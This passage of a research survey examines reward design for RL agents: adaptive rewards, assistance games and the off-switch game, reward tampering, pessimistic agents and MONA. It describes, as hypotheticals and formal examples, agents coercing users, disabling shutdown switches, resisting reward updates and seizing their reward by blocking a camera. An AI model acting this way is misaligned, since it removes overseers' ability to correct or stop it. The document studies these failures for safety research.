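He calls the resulting set of reward functions "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If a powerful agent would do something terrible under every setting of the reward weights, a sophisticated way of choosing the setting doesn't help. An agent rewarded for the user's heart rate, sleep and steps could force the user to exercise forever under threat of death, and changing the weights on those measures would not make force less effective.

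This argument depends on every setting being bad, but many would do little harm in an app that can only send messages. Silver and Sutton's network also receives the agent's interactions with the user as input, so it could in principle learn to penalize coercion. The network would then be a trained model of what users approve of, and a strong planner would search for plans that the model overrates.

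The agent can end up maximizing the user feedback itself. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that the feedback could be viewed as the agent's overall objective, with the adjustable reward as a means to it. Byrnes doubts that this is exactly equivalent to the two loops. In either case, he argues, an agent that benefits from good feedback can get more of it by forcing people to give it, or by altering them so that they show more happiness and less distress.

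Keeping the feedback out of the agent's reward would not remove the problem if the agent can foresee the effects of feedback. In the fitness example, the original weights give 9 points for a month of walks and 8 for a month of runs, so a year of walks is worth 108. If the user complains after the first month, the agent will switch to runs for the other eleven, and the total by the original weights will be 97. Preventing the complaint is therefore worth 11 points, and the agent might do it by telling the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress. A designer could instead make the agent count whatever reward it will receive after the weights change. The agent would then have less reason to defend the old weights, but it would have a reason to coax the user into giving feedback that makes high scores easy.

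The outer loop can learn only from mistakes that people notice and survive. Byrnes imagines an agent whose goal is to help someone learn Spanish over five years. It copies itself, earns or steals money around the world in case it proves useful, and finally bribes or threatens the examiner. The user sees an excellent exam result and has nothing to complain about. In effect, the outer loop automates what engineers do when they watch an agent and fix its reward, so it stops working once the agent can plan around the fix. Stuart Russell tries to avoid this by having the agent treat feedback as evidence of what people want rather than as a score to raise.

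### Disagreements about the diagnosis

One commenter thought that human feedback would fix the fitness and Spanish examples, because an agent early in training would be too weak to force anyone to approve of it. Any attempt would earn bad feedback, and the agent would learn not to try. The commenter considered goal misgeneralization a more likely failure.

Byrnes replied with a chess example. AlphaZero learns that losing its queen is bad, but it can still discover positions in which sacrificing the queen wins. An agent capable of running a company would likewise explore widely enough to reconsider strategies that had once failed. The analogy works best for an agent that plans, because it can imagine coercing people without risking being caught. A model-free agent would have to try coercion on real people, who might catch it while it was still weak.

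Another commenter argued that companies will have to solve specification gaming before their agents become very capable, because otherwise the agents will produce research papers that look good but contain nothing that works, and progress will stall. Byrnes answered that a company could have a person press a reward button only after checking the result. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, the person waits until the money is in the bank and an investigation has found nothing wrong. This would work until the agent could seize the button, so such feedback could be profitable for years without being safe.

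The two also disagreed about how easily people can check an AI's work. The commenter thinks that in many fields checking work is much easier than doing it, and so hopes that AIs can take over much of alignment research. Byrnes thinks an agent rewarded for that research would learn to produce convincing arguments, whether or not they were correct. He points out that alignment researchers have disagreed for years, so some of them must already be persuaded by bad arguments.

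A third commenter expected such patches to work in every case that developers test, and then to fail in more extreme ones. Someone replied that the danger depends on how capable AI is when the patches fail. If they fail early, companies will have to invest in alignment, and if they fail late, AI may already have helped to solve the problem. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can automate research on making AI more capable but the patches fail before it can automate alignment research. Another reply objected that this assumes AI companies learn from such failures, and said that so far they have not.

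Sutton questioned the worry in a talk, asking whether the threat is a property of AIs that "don't even exist yet" or something people project onto them. Byrnes responded that Sutton's own chapter uses reasoning about future agents' algorithms to predict their abilities, and that the same method applies to their motives. Sutton replied on X in April 2025. Byrnes answered him there and linked to both replies from his post, but did not withdraw his objection.

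### Ineffable Intelligence and the lack of tests

Silver is now pursuing this vision at his company, Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why their venture-capital firm, Sequoia, invested. They describe an agent that will learn without pretraining or human data, and call the Era of Experience the company's "north star". They do not mention safety or explain what the agent's reward will be, so the 2025 chapter is the best guide to how the company might approach both.

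The chapter's safety proposal is hard to apply to this plan, because an agent that learns without human data has no users to correct it. Silver and Sutton's partial answer is that people can be part of the environment. They note that a dog learns entirely from experience, some of which is of humans. But Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation without people, neither user feedback nor slow physical trials will restrain the agent until it leaves the simulation, and by then it may be very capable.

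Silver's earlier successes provide little evidence about adaptive rewards. Huang and Lin write that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But the rules of Go define winning exactly, and the score doesn't depend on user feedback. Silver and Sutton write that such agents never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

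Silver and Sutton report no experiment with a reward network that adapts to user feedback, but a small one seems feasible. Researchers could give a health agent some actions that improve a simulated user's health and others that only inflate the user's ratings. They could then measure which kind of action the network comes to reward more as the agent plans further ahead.

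## Stuart Russell's agents that are uncertain about what people want

Silver and Sutton's agent always has a definite reward to maximize, and user feedback changes what that reward is. Russell would instead give the agent one permanent goal, to satisfy people's preferences, and leave it uncertain what those preferences are. The agent would treat what people say and do as evidence about their preferences. It would gain nothing by threatening a user into giving a high rating, because people praise anything under threat, so the rating would not be evidence that the user was happy. This works only if the agent knows how people behave under threat, and much of the dispute over Russell's proposal is about whether programmers can give an agent a good enough model of people.

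### One reward that only the person knows

Russell and three colleagues put the idea into mathematical form. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a person and a robot who share one reward and try to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are what the person and the robot do, and $\theta$ stands for what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a prior probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities by watching the person. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

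An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers a person's reward from behaviour. But a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own might watch someone make coffee and then want coffee for itself. The older method also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, whereas in an assistance game the person has a reason to teach the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. If the person considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot learns that she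 values the two about equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The programmers of such a robot have to write a prior over what people might want and a model of how people with those wants behave, rather than write down what is good, which Byrnes says nobody knows how to do.

### Why the agent would leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent uncertain about what people want can have a reason to accept shutdown without a rule requiring it. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

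Suppose the robot's action is worth either +4 or −2 to the person, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1. If it turns itself off, the value is 0. If it defers, the person allows the action when it is worth 4 and presses the switch when it is worth −2, so the expected value is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. The robot leaves the switch working because the person will use it only to prevent a loss.

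In general, let $U$ be the value of the action and $\pi(U)$ the probability that the person allows it. The robot's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

If the person always chooses correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that treats the switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, has no such incentive, because the event carries no information about $U$.

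People make mistakes, however. If the person chooses wrongly with probability $p$, deferring is worth ½(1 − $p$) × 4 + ½$p$ × (−2) = 2 − 3$p$. This beats acting at once only when $p$ is below 1/3. The limit gets stricter as the robot becomes more confident. If it gives probability $q$ to the action being worth +4, it defers only when $p$ is below $(1-q)/(1+q)$:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
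|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5% |
| 99% | 3.94 | 3.96 | 0.5% |

A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But the same calculation would lead an overconfident robot to ignore a competent adult. Programmers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want cannot choose anything useful to propose. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available.

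In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) questions other assumptions behind the result. The paper describes an assistant that thinks a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Because asking adds only 0.5, the assistant would do better not to ask if more than about 1.2 percent of the answers were garbled in transmission.

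Neth also points out that the theorem assumes an agent that maximizes average value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and an agent that allows for its own errors can have a reason to refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can too, and designers might want that kind of caution. Asking the user could also change what they want, and the agent might then steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

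### Building houses in Minecraft

To solve an assistance game exactly, an agent must plan for every goal the person might have and every way the person might reveal it. Earlier experiments therefore used few possible goals, usually about ten or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a Minecraft-based game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint the assistant cannot see, and the assistant can also place and break blocks. Each correct change by either player earns a shared reward of +1, and each wrong one −1.

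Their algorithm extends AlphaZero, whose search requires a known reward and next state. In this game both are uncertain, because the reward depends on the hidden blueprint and the next state depends on what the person does. So Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action from the game so far. The search simulates a move by the assistant, samples a likely move by the person and averages the reward over the possible blueprints. If the network predicts a 70 percent chance that a plank belongs in a spot, placing one there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40 percent the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait and watch.

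Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated person, so the simulation had to be realistic. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of human behaviour. The two models based on the assumption that people maximize reward finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. Assistants trained with those two models performed worst. The researchers chose a model that combines search with imitation of the recorded people. It finished 26 percent in the same time.

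Laidlaw and colleagues first compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a common model-free RL algorithm, using a simpler simulated person. PPO learned to build almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. The best PPO variant built 7 percent of the house, compared with 27 percent for AssistanceZero. That variant received reward only for blocks the assistant placed, and they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might benefit from preventing the person from building.

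They then compared it with two assistants that learned by imitation, this time using the more realistic simulated person:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts what the builder will do next | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people each built one house several times, alone and with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

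The imitation baseline had only nine expert sessions to learn from, which weakens the comparison. More importantly, the experiment measured helpfulness, not safety. The assistant had no off switch, and the worst it could do was misplace blocks. Its prior was also accurate, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The assistant did just as well when the researchers removed the search after training, so an assistance agent, too, might act without a plan that anyone could check.

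Russell's proposal fits model-based agents better than language models, because a planner has an obvious place for an uncertain reward. He made a similar point in an exchange with Yudkowsky, published in Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone knows how to give modern AI such a goal, and Russell cited AlphaZero as a system that still uses old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky answered that programmers can give an agent like MuZero a goal about its sensor readings, or about an environment they fully understand, but do not know how to give it a goal about actual objects beyond its camera. AssistanceZero does not solve this problem, because its programmers wrote the Minecraft world and could define every block.

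### Deciding when to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest training language models with assistance games. One model would play a user with a task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would earn nothing by fooling the user, because the judge would go by the task description and not the user's reaction. But the judge would be a trained model too, and strong optimization would tend to find its mistakes.

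In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply the framework to language models without training them further. They write that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals expressed in ordinary language. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates possible answers to a question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user. In the off-switch example, deferring is worth 1 more than acting, so such an agent would ask only if the burden of the interruption were less than 1.

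On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the simulated users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR often estimated that asking first had no benefit, which is sensible when a mistake is reversible. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, asked fewer questions when allowed more reasoning effort. REVOIR takes its guesses about users and its estimates of reward from language models, so its understanding of people comes mostly from imitation. An agent built by RL alone would have to get that understanding some other way.

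Two theoretical papers from July 2026 study how much computation it takes to find good strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. In the long run, these guarantee at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* solves some games exactly while looking only a short way ahead, but this works only when a single step can resolve the assistant's uncertainty.

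### When the prior or the model of people is wrong

The off-switch theorem applies to an agent whose beliefs about what people want are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes small games in which a programming error makes the agent's beliefs unsound. In one game, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the person, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1. In 10 percent of cases, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

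An agent with this error believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It prefers that action whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing the person communicates about $\theta$, including an order to shut down, can change its choice. In half of the games with this error, or 5 percent of all games, the person loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 per game across all games, and the person can never win more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value however well the person plays. The agent is uncertain about $\theta$ but certain of its incorrect formula.

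Carey adds that a wrong prior can also remove the agent's incentive to accept shutdown. These examples prove that this can happen, but they don't show how often it would. They matter because people need an off switch most when the programmers have made a mistake.

Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command raises the best expected result in Carey's game to 0.9, but the faulty agent still avoids situations in which the person can press the button whenever possible. A large reward for shutting down makes the agent shut down even when it is working properly. If the programmers instead set the reward to exactly what the agent would lose by shutting down, even a tiny benefit from dismantling the button, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the agent dismantle it.

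Smitha Milli and colleagues suggest testing the agent's model of people. The agent obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the person's orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. Carey's counterexample is an agent that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, passes the test and then always carries out the bad action.

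He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system, in an agent with no reason to remove it. He thinks such a design is feasible but leaves it for future work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also makes deference depend less on the agent's uncertainty, by giving deference its own utility functions. It proves that a small set of these is enough to guarantee that the agent accepts correction in a one-step version of the off-switch game. The proof defines a working switch as one that leaves the agent off if the agent waits and the person presses the button. In an agent with a learned world model, somebody would still have to identify which internal states mean "off".

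### When the agent has learned all it can

Even an agent with sound beliefs has an option that the basic off-switch game leaves out. It can disable the switch, study the person until it knows what they want, and then decide. In the earlier example, this is worth 2 if studying the person reveals the answer for certain. Deferring is worth 2 − 3$p$, so the agent prefers to disable its switch if the person ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited because the person's decision is its only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the agent's other sources of information as well as its calibration.

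Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. Alexander illustrates it with an AI whose prior allows for only three human goals: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its horrified programmers try to switch it off. Russell's argument implies that the AI will let them, because they know more than it does about the true goal. But the AI does better by its own standards if it resists, finds out which of the three goals is right and pursues that one, even if that means filling the universe with red paperclips.

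*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that once such an agent can learn nothing more, it maximizes the average of the rewards it still considers possible, as if that average were a fixed reward. A pessimistic agent would instead plan for the worst of them. Yudkowsky adds that the agent can reach this point while still uncertain, because it stops investigating when further evidence is not worth gathering. In his view, since the agent can foresee this, it already has a reason to protect itself from shutdown.

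Russell replied that MIRI's example assumes a terrible prior, one that gives no probability to anything people want. An agent with a broad prior would gradually converge on the truth, and in the meantime it would act cautiously and ask permission. He also argued that if the agent ended up with a goal 0.1 percent different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the value, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

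Yudkowsky expects a much larger error than Russell's 0.1 percent. He thinks any learning rule anyone can currently state would settle on an average far from human values, and that maximizing that average would destroy everything people care about. Carey's sign error also counts against Russell's figure, because changing one character in the code turned a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54. The 0.1 percent has to refer to the value people lose, and a programmer cannot predict that loss from the size of a mistake in the code.

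Alexander says the main question is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct. If it could not, ignoring the switch would do little harm, because people would get 2 instead of 2 − 3$p$. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody would need to stop an AI with a perfect learning rule, but objects that an imperfect rule would produce an AI that nobody can stop. A defender of assistance games could argue that an agent with a very long future should spend years checking its conclusions before doing anything irreversible. But checking helps only if the agent's prior includes the truth and its model of people lets it recognize the evidence.

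### People who do not act on what they want

That model has to connect what people want with what they do, but the two are only loosely related. Alexander notes that he rewrote his article several times, frowning and cursing the keyboard, and an agent watching him might conclude that he enjoys writing and deleting articles. He also says that on his worst days he has wished the world did not exist. People also want things without wanting their consequences, and they can approve of something described one way and condemn it described another way. Programmers would have to decide how the agent should interpret such actions and wishes.

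Alexander suggests that assistance games only replace the problem of writing down human values with the problem of writing down rules for inferring them. Russell considers this progress, and compares it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but does not accept that anyone knows such a rule.

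The agent cannot avoid the difficulty by obeying, either. As *The Veto Variable* recounts, Milli and colleagues showed that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. But that advantage depends on the agent having a good model of the person.

Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment is somewhat encouraging, because 18 recorded sessions were enough to make a useful model of how people build houses. But the researchers had the blueprint for each house, so they knew what each builder wanted and could see how the builder's actions differed from it. Nobody has a comparable description of what people want from the future, so programmers could not check a model of those wants in the same way.

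Another approach is to help people without inferring their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to bring people quickly to points where they have many choices. The assistant writes the code that a language model can easily predict and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. This avoids the risk of guessing wrong about what the programmer wants. But an assistant that writes only what is predictable could not do the original work that people want an AGI to do.

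## Pessimism, short horizons and legal limits for long-term planning agents

An assistance game protects people only if programmers give the agent a good model of them. Michael Cohen, who has worked with Russell at Berkeley, studies safeguards that do not need such a model. One is to build agents that judge each plan by the worst result they consider plausible. Another is a law against building the most capable long-term planners, which he fears would take control of their own reward.

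### Why a planner might take control of its reward

Reward tampering means gaining reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the task. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent may do this because it cannot infer from the reward what the reward was meant to represent.

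Cohen illustrates the problem in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box is never wrong, so nobody has to write code that defines a good world. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward.

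The agent has to work out whether its reward is the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera, because both theories fit everything it has seen. It can find out by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent is planning for the next 1,000 days, with no discounting. If it spends a day testing the card, it loses at most 0.4 in reward. If reward depends on what the camera sees, the card adds 0.6 a day, or about 600 in total. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent assigns this a probability above about 1 in 1,500. The test will also succeed, because the agent's computer receives whatever the camera sees.

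The agent would then want to keep the card in place. The University of Oxford's summary of the argument, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, compares the agent to a heroin addict whose mind the drug does not impair. The agent might eliminate anyone who could remove the card. More energy would always help it protect the camera, even if only against something as unlikely as a comet, so it would end up taking the energy people need to grow food.

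Cohen and colleagues base this conclusion on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of theories about its environment, including theories about where reward comes from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the theory its designers intended.
4. Testing the theories against each other costs little, whichever is true.
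5. An agent with enough kinds of action available can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win.

The card example shows how strong the bias towards the intended theory would have to be to prevent the test. The claim about what an agent can achieve is easier to dispute. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the claim fails for an AI restricted to simple actions, although internet access would make many complex actions possible. The same article compares beating an advanced AI to beating AlphaGo at Go. But Go players start out roughly equal, whereas people would start out controlling the power stations, so the agent might not be able to win.

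Critics have mostly objected that the agent might not want reward at all, as Turner argues. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic described a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but refuses them because they would change what he wants. Like the monk, an agent could understand where its reward comes from without pursuing it. Cohen replied that he can predict what an agent pursuing reward would do without knowing its deeper motives, just as anyone can predict that Edward Snowden would be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, whatever his reasons for going. The critic answered that someone who plays a video game for a high score may not want to get it by cheating.

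Cohen's reply works for a planner that explicitly compares futures by their expected reward, but less well for an agent whose critic has learned to value something else, as the critic in CoinRun did. Even so, as Pope suggested, such an agent might seize control of the reward to protect its values.

How much the agent would do to protect the camera depends on how far ahead it plans. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a reward a year away counts for almost nothing, so the agent would have no reason to guard against a comet, though it might still hold up the card.

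### Judging future plans by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between an agent changing its reward function, for example by rewriting the code, and giving that function false information, for example by holding a card in front of a camera.

To stop an agent from wanting to rewrite the code, they propose what they call current-reward-function optimization, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007. An ordinary RL agent maximizes the rewards it will receive, even if the reward function has changed by then. Their agent predicts what will happen in the world but scores it with the reward function it has now. If $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that time and $k$ the present, the agent's objective changes from

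$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers and can deliver 10 a day. It could also rewrite its code to award itself 1,000 points a day for doing nothing. An ordinary planner would rewrite the code because 1,000 is more than 10. A planner that scores futures with its current reward function predicts that no parcels would arrive after the rewrite, so it scores that future at 0 and leaves the code alone.

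Now suppose the owners want the robot to deliver letters instead and are about to update its reward function. The robot may foresee that it will stop delivering parcels after the update. Its daily score under the current function would then fall from 10 to 0, so it has a reason to prevent the update. Everitt and colleagues show that a different planning rule removes this reason. Under this rule, the robot plans as if it will keep serving its current function even if the code changes. It then expects to deliver 10 parcels a day with or without the update, so it neither resists nor seeks the update. Once the update arrives, it starts delivering letters.

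A small grid world containing rocks and diamonds illustrates the difference. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by, and the agent can also step on tiles that change the function. The best strategy for an ordinary agent is to change the function so that both rocks and diamonds give reward, then collect both. An agent that judges plans by its current function and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that also uses its current function but ignores this change passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

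The result requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people can read the agent's code and will cooperate only if it looks friendly, the agent has a reason to change it. An agent that is indifferent to changes also won't protect its reward function from accidents or a thief who reprograms it. And because it plans on a false assumption about its own future, it may spend one day moving rocks to the goal and the next day taking them away.

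Making an agent indifferent to one kind of intervention also doesn't make it indifferent to others. The parcel robot would accept new reward code, but it would still have a reason to stop its owners from removing its battery, because it can't deliver parcels without power.

Covering the camera with a card needs a different remedy, because it leaves the reward function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues take up Bill Hibbard's suggestion that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world rather than directly on what its sensors show. An agent that has just covered the camera knows that the box still shows 0.4, so its reward would also be 0.4.

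For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90 percent confident the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One version of its world model might represent this as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. LeCun's fixed guardrails have the same difficulty with a world model that keeps learning.

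Another option is to make the reward function something the agent can learn about but cannot influence. Russell's assistance games do this, although Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcefully interrogate people to learn their preferences sooner. They also describe an agent that works out what reward function its users would have given it if it had followed some harmless fixed policy from the start. This agent gains nothing by manipulating its users, because its actual behaviour does not affect what that reward function would have been.

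Everitt and colleagues derived these results from diagrams of cause and effect, not from training agents. If a diagram has no path from an action through the reward function to a reward, this proves that the agent has no incentive to tamper with the reward function. The researchers leave open how to specify a good reward function, and an agent that never tampers with its reward will still pursue a bad one if that is what it is given.

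### Assuming the worst and deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to avoid disasters that its reward function does not cover. The agent has many possible world models, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. It adds models to a set, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across that set is best. A mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, can act in its place when asked.

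Suppose an agent has three world models, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, under which an action has values of 10, 8 and −50 respectively. Cohen and Hutter keep rewards between 0 and 1, but larger numbers make the effect easier to see.

| How the agent judges the action | Models it considers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| By the average | All three | 3.4 |
| By the worst case, $\beta$ = 0.85 | The two likeliest | 8 |
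| By the worst case, $\beta$ = 0.95 | All three | −50 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the agent considers only the two most likely models, whose combined probability is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.95, it must also consider the model that predicts disaster, so it rejects the action and, if its other options look just as bad, defers to the mentor. The agent with the lower threshold is bolder than one that averages the models' predictions, because it ignores the unlikely disaster. This kind of pessimism makes an agent cautious only if the threshold is high enough to include the models that predict disaster.

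To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent picks one world model and one theory of how the mentor behaves, each at random in proportion to its probability. It estimates the value the mentor would achieve if both were right. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also defers whenever its best worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

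Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring falls towards zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world model. The proof compares this model with a rival that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the rival's initial probability divided by that of the true model, and this ratio stays the same until $E$ happens because the evidence fits both models equally well. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the rival in the set, any plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses something else or defers.

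The required threshold can be very close to 1. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 99 percent guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. The agent could first learn from a long period in which the mentor takes every action. If this raised the probability of the true model to 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.999995 would be enough.

The designers do not have to describe the disaster in advance or even be able to recognize it. This partly answers Byrnes's premise that nobody can write a safe reward function, because the agent can avoid a harm that the function omits. Pessimism would also discourage reward tampering, since covering the camera is unprecedented if nobody has done it.

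But the theorem does not distinguish between good and bad events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid starting the first AI-made pandemic might also refuse to release the first cure for a disease. With enough pessimism, the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

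The theorem also allows the mentor to cause the disaster, so the mentor has to be safe. And the true world model must be among those the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter make this nearly certain by letting the agent consider every world model that a computer could simulate, but no real computer could update the probabilities of so many models. They write that the agent is tractable only when its models are very simple.

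They hope that others will find practical approximations. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen said he had been trying to build a pessimistic agent using a statistical method called Gaussian processes, but that something was not working. Seo and Bajcsy's robot arm suggests that limited forms of worst-case planning can work, though it also shows how hard pessimism is to tune.

### Rewarding one step at a time

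Another way to discourage tampering is to train the agent so that it gains nothing from setting up a later reward. Cohen compares this with training a dog. A dog that plans will find the owner who hands out treats, because being in the same room makes a treat more likely. A short-sighted dog could still learn tricks but would have no reason to look for its owner.

A dog like that would not be much use for long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to solve this problem by having an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent chooses the action that maximizes

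$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. In a model-based agent, this would amount to planning one step ahead and replacing the critic's estimate with the overseer's. The method builds on the idea of approval-directed agents, which Byrnes also draws on, but it changes how the agent learns and does not try to give it pride in its conduct.

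MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which is enough alone. The simplest test of MONA is a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with another box and then score twice. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and a penalty of 0.01 for each step.

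If the honest route takes 6 steps and the trick takes 15, they earn 0.94 and 1.85 respectively, so an agent trained by ordinary RL learns to block the camera. Under MONA, the agent compares plans only by the reward for their first step. If the overseer gives 0.9 for pushing a box towards the hole and 0.2 for pushing one towards the camera, the agent pushes the box towards the hole. This works even if the overseer does not recognize the trick, as long as it does not see how a box in front of the camera would help.

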